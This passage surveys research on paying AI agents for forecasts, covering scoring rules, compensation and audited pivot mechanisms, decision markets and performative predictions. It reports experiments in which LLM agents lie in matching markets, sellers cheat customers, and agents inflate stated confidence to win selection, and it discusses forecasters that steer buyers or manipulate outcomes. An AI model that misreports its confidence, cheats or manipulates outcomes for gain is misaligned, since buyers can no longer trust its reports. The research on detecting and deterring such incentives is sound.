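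The same data show that payment can change the accuracy a buyer gets even if the models themselves don't respond to money, because it can change which model is most profitable for an operator to use. GPT-5.4 answered 82.5% of the questions correctly and cost about 20 cents for 20 answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answered 78% correctly and cost 3 cents. If a buyer pays 25 cents per correct answer, the operator's profit on 20 answers is $3.92 with GPT-5.4 and $3.87 with Gemini. At 5 cents per correct answer, the profit is 62 cents with GPT-5.4 and 75 cents with Gemini. An operator that picked the best model for each task would reach 93.1% accuracy.

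### Betting with fictional coins

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), a small pilot study, found signs of a response to payment. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three others (Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) predicted which answers would be right. In the control condition, the three predictors only predicted "correct" or "incorrect". In the other condition, they started with a million fictional coins, staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds, and were told to finish with as many coins as possible. Each condition had nine runs of 600 predictions.

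The betting runs were right 81.5% of the time and the control runs 79.1%, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.089). From the first round to the last, accuracy improved by 12.0 percentage points in the betting runs and 2.9 in the control runs, a statistically significant difference. Part of that difference comes from the betting runs' poor start. They were 4.1 points less accurate than the controls in the first round and 4.9 points more accurate in the last.

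The stakes were more informative than the change in accuracy.

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Only two of the 170 largest bets lost. A buyer could use stakes like these to decide which forecasts to rely on, although the largest bets made up 3% of the total. Todasco didn't test whether the coins were necessary. The control runs included no confidence levels, so asking for a confidence level might have revealed just as much.

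The bets also don't fit a provider that maximises its expected payment. If a model assigns probability q to its prediction being right, its expected gain from staking s coins is s(2q − 1). When q is above one half, a larger stake increases that gain, so a model maximising its expected payment would bet the maximum on the predictions it rates most likely to be right until its coins ran out, and the minimum on the rest. With the bankrolls in these runs, that would have meant about 850 bets of 100,000 coins. Instead, the models spread their coins over thousands of smaller bets, as a cautious gambler would.

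If models are as cautious with payments for forecasts as they were with Todasco's coins, even a strictly proper rule may not get them to report their exact probabilities. Liu and Saona showed that a risk-averse provider may move its report towards 50% to make its payment more certain. Todasco's result is only weak evidence of this, because the coins were worthless and the models may have been following familiar advice about betting.

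### Lying when the rules reward it

Payment rules also need to work when a provider looks for profitable lies. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested this in simulated markets where five job seekers apply to five companies, each with one vacancy. Each job seeker submits a ranking of the companies, and a fixed procedure matches job seekers to companies. An agent can submit its true preferences or a false ranking that might get it a better place.

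Whether lying helps depends on the matching procedure. Under the Boston mechanism, once commonly used to assign school places in that city, every acceptance is final. Suppose a job seeker prefers company X to company Y, but X will choose somebody else. If she ranks X first, Y may have filled its vacancy by the time X rejects her and she applies there, so she does better to rank Y first. Under deferred acceptance, companies accept applicants provisionally and can replace them if better ones apply later, so she loses nothing by ranking X first. Ranking the companies honestly is then her dominant strategy.

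The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers tried five sets of preferences and three descriptions of the market (jobs, high schools and nurseries), with 100 trials of each combination. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find. In the prompts, the researchers explained each procedure without naming it or saying whether honesty was the best strategy.

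False rankings were far more common under the Boston mechanism than under any other procedure. Many agents that submitted one got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. When honesty was the best strategy, agents were usually honest, and more often than people in comparable experiments.

| Procedure | Is honesty always the best strategy? | Honest agents | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
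| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Applicants choose in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The first two rows use the same preferences and instructions for agents and people, while the third is a looser comparison. The efficiency-adjusted version of deferred acceptance cancels applications that displaced somebody else but ultimately failed, which occasionally lets a participant gain by lying. Agents lied more under it than under the ordinary version, but many of their lies left them worse off.

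Other results fit the theory less well. Honesty is also a dominant strategy under top trading cycles, a procedure in which applicants trade their priorities with one another, but in most settings only 70 to 90% of the Gemini agents were honest. Agents also lied more when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries. The rules were identical, so a provider that cared only about its payoff would have behaved the same way in each case.

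Some agents named the procedures and their dominant strategies in their reasoning, although the prompts contained neither. They may have been recalling published advice instead of working out the best ranking. Such recall would help a buyer who uses a well-known rule such as the Brier score, since much of the training text about it recommends honesty. Recall would help less with an unusual rule, such as scoring a provider against the others' fused estimate with an adjusted variance.

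### Sellers that cheat and customers that misread prices

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied a market closer to the sale of forecasts, because customers cannot tell how much work their problem required. Four sellers and four customers, all running on GPT-5.1, trade repairs. Each customer's problem is equally likely to be large or small, and fixing it is worth 10 to the customer. An expensive repair costs the seller 6 and fixes both kinds of problem, while a cheap one costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems. The seller knows which repair the customer needs. A customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

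Sellers received one of four objectives: none, maximising their own payoff, fairness towards the customer, or maximising the total payoff of seller and customer. The researchers ran 50 single-round markets for each objective under three sets of rules.

When nothing prevented cheating, sellers with no objective and those told to maximise their own payoff always planned to do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one, as the standard economic model predicts for a self-interested seller. One sentence asking for fairness or the highest total payoff almost eliminated the cheating. But sellers without such a sentence charged an average of 7 or 8 for the expensive repair, and no customer bought. The standard model predicts that competition would push that price down to 3.

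The customers' mistakes are clearest under a rule that made sellers charge for the repair they actually did. A seller then earns more from the repair with the larger margin between price and cost, so a customer can work out from the prices which repair the seller will provide. If the margins are equal, the seller has no reason to cheat, and the standard model assumes it will be honest.

| Sellers' objective | Average prices, cheap and expensive | Seller's margins | Customer's expected gain in the standard model | Customers who bought |
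|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 7 | 2 and 1 | 1 | all |
| Maximise own payoff | 5 and 9 | 3 and 3 | 3 | none |

According to the model, customers should have refused the first offer, which is worth less than the 1.6 they get by staying out, and accepted the second. They did the opposite, apparently because they looked at the prices and ignored the margins. Refusing the second offer may still have saved them money, since many of those sellers planned to cheat despite the equal margins. The agents had also answered comprehension questions about the rules, and GPT-5.1 got them all right, so an agent that can correctly answer questions about a payment rule evidently won't always act on it.

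The researchers also ran markets that lasted 16 rounds, in which agents saw their own past results, but experience didn't solve the problem. When sellers were maximising their own payoff and nothing prevented cheating, prices fell and almost every customer was buying by the fourth round. If customers could recognise individual sellers, the four customers earned a total of $55 on average, less than the $102 they would have earned by staying out. If they couldn't recognise sellers, they earned $160. With sellers that had no stated objective, recognition instead raised the customers' total from $103 to $184. A buyer therefore can't assume that reputation will discipline sellers when other agents do the buying.

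Together, the two studies suggest that models find a simple profitable lie more reliably than they work out what other agents' incentives imply. A provider paid according to an outcome or a random audit needs to understand only its own payment, but one paid for agreement also has to judge what the others will report.

### How people respond to the same kind of rule

People don't behave as the theory assumes either. The economists Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson ran experiments with a truthful payment rule, the quadratic rule, and used lottery payments so that a dislike of risk was no reason to misreport. Participants who received details of the payments misreported more often than those who knew less about them, and their false reports tended towards the middle of the scale.

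A strictly proper rule can still produce worse reports once people try to work out how to profit from it. An experimenter can avoid this by telling participants only that honesty is in their interest, but a forecast buyer has to publish the formula before an operator will agree to it. The operator could still leave the formula out of the model's prompt. Nobody has shown that models make the mistake that Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found in people, but Llama's large shift after the mention of a Brier score is a reason to check.

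### Models told of a payoff, shown it or trained on it

A bonus offered in the prompt had no effect on accuracy on puzzles, while a sentence about the seller's objective turned near-universal cheating into near-universal honesty. The likely reason for the difference is that the neutral puzzle prompt already asked for the most accurate answer possible, so the bonus gave the model no new goal. The objectives in the repair market changed what counted as success. If so, telling an honest forecaster about a strictly proper rule will change little, because the rule rewards what the forecaster is already doing. But its reports could change a lot if it is told that it must beat its rivals, including how much confidence it claims.

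Showing a model the payoffs has a stronger effect than describing the rule. In the audit experiment by Zhang and colleagues, models chose the most profitable report when a table listed the expected reward for each one, and adapted far less when they had to calculate the rewards themselves. An operator can't give a forecaster that table without already knowing what the forecaster believes, and can show only what each report would pay for each outcome. Under a quadratic rule with a maximum of $1, for example, a report of 70% pays 91 cents if the event happens and 51 cents if it doesn't, while a report of 90% pays 99 cents or 19 cents. The model still has to weight these amounts by how likely it thinks each outcome is, and none of these experiments tested whether it can.

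Feedback after each round can also show agents their payoffs, but the results are mixed. Todasco's models improved faster when they could see their winnings, while Erlei and Meub's customers kept buying at a loss despite the feedback.

Training a model on a scoring rule doesn't require describing the payment to it. The training experiments don't show whether a model trained this way would change its reports again if its prompt announced a different payment.

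Real sellers of forecasts rarely use models in the way the experiments did, with offers of bonuses or coins. Metaculus' bots are given a job-interview prompt and Mantic's model is trained, but neither is offered money for a forecast. Their operators can still change the set-up after seeing what earns most. A commercial seller is therefore best described as an operator who responds to payment and runs either a trained model or an untrained one that ignores payment.

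That operator may respond slowly, because earnings vary by chance. Suppose one prompt leads a model to report 80% for events that happen 70% of the time, and another leads it to report 70%. Under the quadratic rule with a maximum of $1, the honest 70% reports earn only 1 cent more per question on average. Even if the operator runs both prompts on the same questions, it needs about 520 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. An operator that understands scoring rules can choose the prompt that produces honest reports without this comparison.

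### The missing experiment

No experiment described here pays an agent for forecasts under rules that call for different reports. One could start by asking the same agents the same questions under the logarithmic rule, under the simple rule that rewards exaggeration, and with no mention of payment. An agent that believes 70% and maximises its payment would report 70% under the logarithmic rule and 100% under the simple one. An agent that ignores payment would report 70% in all three cases. If an agent's answers vary by about 10 percentage points, as GPT-5's did, around 60 questions would be enough to detect an average shift of 5 points, without waiting for any outcomes.

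Testing effort requires a separate experiment in which the agent pays for research. In the earlier example, research moved a forecast from 50% to either 70% or 30%, which raised the expected payment under a $1 quadratic rule by 4 cents. The agent should therefore do this research if it costs 2 cents but not if it costs 6 cents. Researchers would need to let the agent decide when to stop, and to record its searches and token use as well as its accuracy.

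Both tests should compare agents that only read a description of the scoring rule, agents that also see the payment for each report and outcome, and agents trained on one rule and then offered another. Researchers would also need to pay human operators real money and let them choose the models, prompts and budgets, to find out what a buyer would get. Some of those operators should receive a flat fee, so that researchers can measure the scoring rule's effect by comparing the two groups' forecasts.

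## When the forecast decides who gets work or what the buyer does

The second disagreement among the four views is about providers that gain more from a forecast than the payment for it. A scoring rule keeps a provider honest only if the provider has nothing else at stake, but providers often have an interest in the choices buyers make using their forecasts. An agent that rates its own work may get more work by giving itself a high rating, and one that compares suppliers may earn a commission from one of them. Supporters of payment answer that the buyer can cancel such interests with a further payment, but the buyer has to know how large the interests are to do that.

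### Overstating to pass a cut-off

Suppose a platform asks six agents to answer a question and state how likely their answer is to be useful. It passes on the two answers with the highest stated probabilities. Later it scores every agent with the quadratic rule, 1 − (r − x)², where r is the stated probability and x is 1 if the answer was useful and 0 if not. One agent estimates that its answer has a 50% chance of being useful, but it must state more than 60% to be selected. Reporting 61% lowers its expected score by 0.11², or about 0.012. If selection is worth 0.05 to the agent, it gains about 0.038 by exaggerating.

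Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, give the general condition. Let b be the benefit of selection, η the weight of the score and d the overstatement that takes the agent past the cut-off. Exaggerating pays whenever

b > η·d².

With η = 1 and b = 0.05, overstatements of up to about 0.22 pay.

Raising the weight of the score deters only large exaggerations. A weight of 5 makes overstatements of more than 10 percentage points unprofitable, but an agent whose honest forecast is 1 point below the cut-off would still exaggerate unless the weight were at least 500. The agent gets the full benefit as soon as its report crosses the cut-off, while the loss in score shrinks with the square of the overstatement, so no finite weight is enough for every agent.

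Exaggeration can also give the job to the wrong agent. An agent that believes 50% and gains 0.05 from selection can profitably report up to 72%, while one that believes 55% but gains only 0.02 can profitably report only up to 69%. If they compete for one place, the weaker candidate can win by reporting a higher probability, because it gains more from being selected.

### Deducting what the provider gains

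In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) proposes that the buyer subtract from the provider's payment whatever the provider gains from the buyer's decision. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor books the hall.

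Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast is above 40%, the kickback is $20, and the forecaster earns 100·[1 − (r − x)²] dollars. A forecaster that believes the chance of rain is 30% expects $79.00 if it reports 30%. If it reports 41%, it expects $77.79 plus the kickback, or $97.79. Even a forecaster certain of a dry day would gain by reporting 41%. If the mayor deducts $20 from the forecaster's pay whenever she books the hall, reporting 41% brings an expected $77.79 in total, so the truthful report is again the best choice.

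Boutilier proves that any payment rule that keeps a forecaster honest when they have a stake in the decision must be a proper score minus their benefit from that decision. He calls this a compensation rule, although the forecaster may see the deduction as a fine.

The deduction can make the forecaster prefer not to forecast at all. If the largest possible score were $10 instead of $100, an honest forecast of 30% would earn $7.90. A forecaster that expected the mayor to book the hall anyway would earn more by staying silent and keeping its $20. To prevent this, the mayor must set the score high enough that an honest forecaster always expects to earn at least as much as it would get from the decision it likes best.

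The buyer has to know what the provider gains from each possible decision and how that gain varies with the outcome. It doesn't have to reveal how it will decide. The mayor can publish the scoring rule, promise to deduct the forecaster's benefit from whichever venue she books, and keep the 40% threshold secret. The forecaster only needs to be able to check her decision afterwards.

Small errors in estimating the forecaster's stake cause limited losses. If the mayor's estimate of the kickback is off by at most $1, the forecaster can gain at most $1 by lying, so it will misreport by at most 10 percentage points. That changes the decision only when the forecaster's belief is within 10 points of the threshold, where the mayor loses less by choosing the wrong venue. She can reduce the loss further by using a score that penalizes errors more heavily around the threshold.

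A platform that assigns the work may know what fees an agent would earn if selected. It is much less likely to know about the commission an agent's operator would get from a recommended service, or the value of the customer data that comes with a job. Boutilier advises using experts whose interests match the buyer's or are small compared with what the buyer has at stake. For a buyer of forecasts, that often means asking an agent that cannot win the work.

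### The audited pivot mechanism

Sometimes the agents competing for work are the only ones that can judge their own chances. Zhou and colleagues designed a payment for this case. Each agent first completes its answer, then reports a probability r that the answer is relevant. The platform has a limited number of places, each with a value v, and assigns them so that the total of v·r is as large as possible. It then pays each agent

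−G − P + (z/ε)·[v·y + η·S(r, y)].

- G is the benefit the agent gets from selection. Subtracting it is Boutilier's compensation.
- P is the pivot charge, the loss in reported value that the agent's presence causes the others. The platform works out the best assignment without the agent and compares what the others would have got with what they actually get.
- z is 1 if the platform audits the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and ε is the chance of an audit. As with earlier random audits, dividing by ε preserves the expected payment but makes actual payments vary more.
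- v·y credits a selected agent with the value of its place if the audit finds its answer relevant (y = 1). An agent without a place has v = 0.
- η·S is a proper score, which every audited agent receives whether or not it was selected.

Suppose there is one place, worth 1, and the best rival reports 0.70. An agent that believes its own answer has a 60% chance of being relevant can honestly report 0.60 and lose the place, or report 0.71 and take it. The score is quadratic with a weight of 1. The benefit G doesn't appear in the table because the agent receives it and pays it back.

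| Report | Expected credit | Pivot charge | Expected score | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.748 | 0.648 |

Exaggerating costs the agent 0.112, of which 0.10 is the difference between the rival's 70% and its own 60%, and 0.012 is the loss in score. The charge works like the price in a second-price auction, because the winner pays what the work would have been worth if the next-best agent had done it.

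Whatever the others report, an agent's only best report is its true belief, q. Apart from the score and a term the agent cannot affect, its expected payoff is v·q plus the reported value of everyone else's places. The platform maximises the same sum with the agent's report, r, in place of q, so reporting r = q makes it choose the assignment that is best for the agent. Other reports can lead to the same assignment, so without the score some false reports would do equally well. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, an agent that believed 16.5% could have reported anything from 1% to 36% without losing anything. The proper score makes those other reports worse for the agent, because only the true belief maximises its expected score.

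Compensation and a proper score are enough for this result, as Boutilier showed and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The credit and the pivot charge make the mechanism more tolerant of the platform's errors. If the platform underestimates the benefit of selection by 0.01, then with compensation and a score alone, an agent can profitably overstate its chance by up to 10 percentage points to pass a rival. Under the full mechanism, the agent also loses the difference between the rival's chance and its own, so only overstatements of up to about 1 point are profitable.

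The proof assumes that agents care only about their average payoff in the current round and that the platform knows G exactly. Audits must not depend on the reports, and they must cover rejected answers as well as selected ones. Each answer is fixed before the agent reports on it, so the mechanism doesn't reward better work or stop an agent from tailoring its answer to the auditor. It also doesn't address collusion or limit the platform's total bill.

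### How language models behaved when selection was at stake

Zhou and colleagues tested six agents on 200 web-search questions, with two agents running on each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The platform would select two agents per question. After the agents had found their documents and stated an initial confidence in them, the researchers asked for a final confidence under three descriptions of the payoff. Only agents whose initial confidence was below the cut-off were eligible to cross it.

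| Payoff described in the prompt | Change in stated confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| None (neutral repeat of the question) | 0 | 0% |
| Benefit from selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit from selection and a proper score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The middle row is strong evidence that models will exaggerate when a prompt rewards it. That experiment comes close to the missing one on payment, because the same agents answered under payoffs that rewarded different reports. But the payoffs were only points, and the agents were judging documents they had found rather than forecasting events.

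The last row doesn't quite fit the theory. Selection was worth 1 and the score had a weight of 1, so any overstatement of less than 100 points was profitable. Agents that maximised their payoff would have crossed the cut-off every time, but almost half did not. They may not have worked out that lying would raise their payoff, or the mention of an accuracy score may have encouraged honesty.

A second experiment supports the first explanation. The researchers gave the models a calculator that listed the expected payoff of each permitted report, without marking the highest. Under the proper score alone, 75.3% of eligible agents now crossed the cut-off. The prompts also differed in other ways, such as showing agents their rivals' reports, but seeing the payoffs evidently didn't make the models more honest under a rule that rewarded lying.

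The table compares that rule with the two rules that make honesty the best choice. The ideal selection is the one the agents' initial confidences would have produced.

| Payment rule, with calculator | Crossed the cut-off | Matched the ideal selection | Chose a highest-paying report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper score alone | 75.3% | 0% | 78.3% |
| Compensation and proper score | 2.1% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
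| Full mechanism | 0.8% | 85.5% | 86.7% |

Compensation accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The full mechanism had slightly fewer crossings, but the simpler rule matched the ideal selection 7 percentage points more often (95% interval 1.5 to 12.5). A platform whose agents have an exact calculator would therefore do better with the simpler rule. The researchers did not test either rule without the calculator, so nobody knows whether a model that only reads a description of the compensation would stop exaggerating.

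In the remaining tests, a program picked the highest-paying report on each agent's behalf, so these tests check the mechanism's arithmetic and its tolerance for errors, not how models behave. When the researchers added random errors to the calculated payoffs, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the selection was wrong in 18.6% of cases under the simpler rule and 11.2% under the full mechanism. When the platform misjudged the benefit of selection by 5%, the share of ideal selections fell from 100% to 46.5% under the full mechanism and to about 15% under the simpler rule. Since selection was worth 1, a 5% underestimate leaves 0.05 of the benefit uncompensated, which is enough to make overstatements of up to 22 points profitable under the simpler rule.

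The same program showed how much exaggeration can hurt a buyer. Six specialist agents diagnosed 50 database failures and competed for two places in the next stage. The success rate was 62.7% with a proper score alone and 90.7% with the full mechanism.

Better calibration does not solve the problem. Letting the agents in the web-search task discuss their answers improved the Brier score of their beliefs from 0.414 to 0.198. When the program then chose their reports under the proper score alone, the selection matched those beliefs on only 2.5% of questions. Anyone who would rather train models than pay them would have to train them to stay honest when exaggerating gets them work, as well as to know how likely they are to be right.

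### When the buyer sees only one result

Boutilier's rule and the audited pivot mechanism both require the buyer to learn the outcome no matter what the buyer decides. The mayor, for example, finds out whether it rained even if the ceremony was indoors. But a buyer that picks one of two suppliers never learns how the other would have done, and an agent can then profit by giving bad advice even if it has no interest in either supplier.

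Othman and Sandholm gave an example in 2010 that Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats. Applied to suppliers, it goes as follows. Supplier A has a 50% chance of delivering on time and supplier B has a 25% chance. The buyer picks the supplier with the higher forecast and pays the agent by the logarithmic rule. If the agent is honest, the buyer picks A and the agent's expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the agent says that A has only a 20% chance, the buyer picks B. The agent's honest forecast for B then has an expected score of

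0.25·ln 0.25 + 0.75·ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The agent earns more by steering the buyer to B, the worse supplier, because B's failure is easier to predict than A's performance. Because the buyer doesn't hire A, it will never find out that the forecast for A was false. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the buyer always picks the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this in general.

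Decision markets collect forecasts for each possible action and use them to choose one. They avoid the problem by choosing partly at random, as Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) describe in *Securities Based Decision Markets*. The buyer gives every action some chance of being chosen, usually a high chance for the one with the best forecast, and divides the agent's score by the chance that the chosen action had. As with random audits, this division gives the agent the same expected payment as if the buyer could try every action and score every forecast.

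In the example, an honest agent expects to score −0.69 − 0.56 = −1.26. An agent that gives A a 20% chance expects to score −0.92 − 0.56 = −1.48. An agent can still change which supplier the buyer probably picks, but it no longer gains by doing so.

This method requires the buyer to sometimes take an action that it expects to be worse. If it picks B 5% of the time, the average chance of on-time delivery falls from 50% to 48.75%. That is a small loss for a routine order, but few people would accept a 5% chance of the wrong surgery. Picking B only 1% of the time reduces the loss, but the agent's score must then be multiplied by 100 when B is picked. The buyer also has to go through with the random choice, which is easier for a program than for a committee.

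Wang and Pfeiffer show how to run such a market without collecting fines from losing forecasters. A trader who thinks B is more likely to deliver on time than its price implies can pay 25 cents for a contract that pays $20 if the buyer picks B and B delivers on time. The trader pays up front and can lose no more than the 25 cents, but will lose it on most contracts simply because the buyer has only a 5% chance of picking B.

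Some buyers can avoid randomising. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of something the buyer will observe whatever it decides. For example, the buyer could place a small test order with both suppliers, pay for forecasts of the test results, and give the main order to the supplier with the better forecast. This works only as well as the test order predicts the main one. A buyer that only needs a recommendation can let the agent choose the supplier and pay it $1 for on-time delivery. The agent expects 50 cents from A and 25 from B, so it picks A, but the buyer doesn't learn either probability. Hudson credits this method to Oesterheld and Conitzer. It also requires the buyer to put a value on every outcome, which is much harder for a public policy than for a delivery.

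Hudson's own solution is to make agents compete. Two or more agents forecast every action, and each receives its score on the chosen action minus the average score of the others. Steering the buyer towards a predictable action no longer helps an agent, because it raises every agent's score equally. The buyer judges each action by the most favourable forecast it receives. If both agents say that A has a 20% chance, either could instead report the true chance, get the buyer to pick A, and beat the other by 0.22. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the buyer takes the action it would most prefer if it knew the truth, and that every agent is honest about that action.

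The main proof assumes that all the agents know the true probabilities. Two copies of one model with the same mistaken belief would score the same, and neither would have a reason to correct the other. The mechanism also doesn't offset the incentive created by a commission from supplier B. Hudson reports that training models on this relative score improved accuracy and removed manipulation they had already learned, but only in a toy environment.

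### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can change its own outcome even when the buyer takes no action. If a newspaper publishes a high chance of a bank run, depositors may withdraw their money and cause one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, analyse this case. In their example, a published forecast p produces a run with probability

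f(p) = p − 1.5·(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, are fixed points, meaning they are still accurate after publication. Suppose the newspaper pays its forecaster by the quadratic rule, up to $1.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Forecaster's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 91 cents |
| 60% | 60% | 76 cents |
| 90% | 90% | 91 cents |
| 100% | 94.6% | 94.6 cents |

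The forecaster earns the most by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is inaccurate, and it makes a run almost certain, whereas an accurate forecast of 10% would probably have avoided one. Even a forecaster that considered only accurate forecasts would earn as much from the 90% forecast as from the 10% one, so honesty alone does not protect the bank.

Weaker influence causes smaller errors. Suppose each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the event's probability by α points. The most profitable report r under the quadratic rule, if it lies between 0 and 1 and α is below one half, satisfies

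r − f(r) = α·(r − ½).

If α is 0.2 and the accurate forecast is 80%, the forecaster does best by reporting 90%, which raises the true probability to only 82%. It gains just 0.6 cents per dollar, but the buyer gets a forecast that is 8 percentage points too high.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't generally solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper rule there are cases where the most profitable forecast is not accurate, even when an accurate forecast exists and is unique. Under fairly mild assumptions about how influence varies, the most profitable forecast is almost never accurate unless it is at an extreme of the scale. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the most profitable forecast was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities. For comparison, two forecasts that each give 100% to a different outcome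 are 1.41 apart. The simulated influence was arbitrary, so errors in a real market could be larger or smaller.

With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, a special scoring rule can bring the most profitable forecast as close to accurate as the buyer likes, but it has to penalise errors very unevenly. If α can be as high as 1 and the buyer tolerates an error of 0.01 on the same distance scale, the researchers' formula penalises a small error near 67% about 130,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. They prove that any rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance, and that no rule can provide the guarantee with three or more outcomes. For yes-or-no forecasts, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits, with a penalty for experts that fail them, and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation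 in that model.

How a developer trains a model may help more than the choice of rule. If each round of training takes the outcomes of the previous forecasts as given, the model learns to match those outcomes and gets no credit for influencing them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this process leads to a fixed point. Which fixed point it reaches depends on where training starts, so it might still settle on the 90% forecast for the bank.

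An operator can accidentally undo this protection by trying several prompts on published forecasts and keeping the one that earns the most. That prompt may earn more because its forecasts make outcomes more certain. Hudson lists this kind of economic competition among the ways a forecasting system could come to manipulate outcomes. A buyer can stop a forecast from directly influencing the outcome by keeping it private until the outcome is known, but anything the buyer does in response to the forecast can still influence the outcome.
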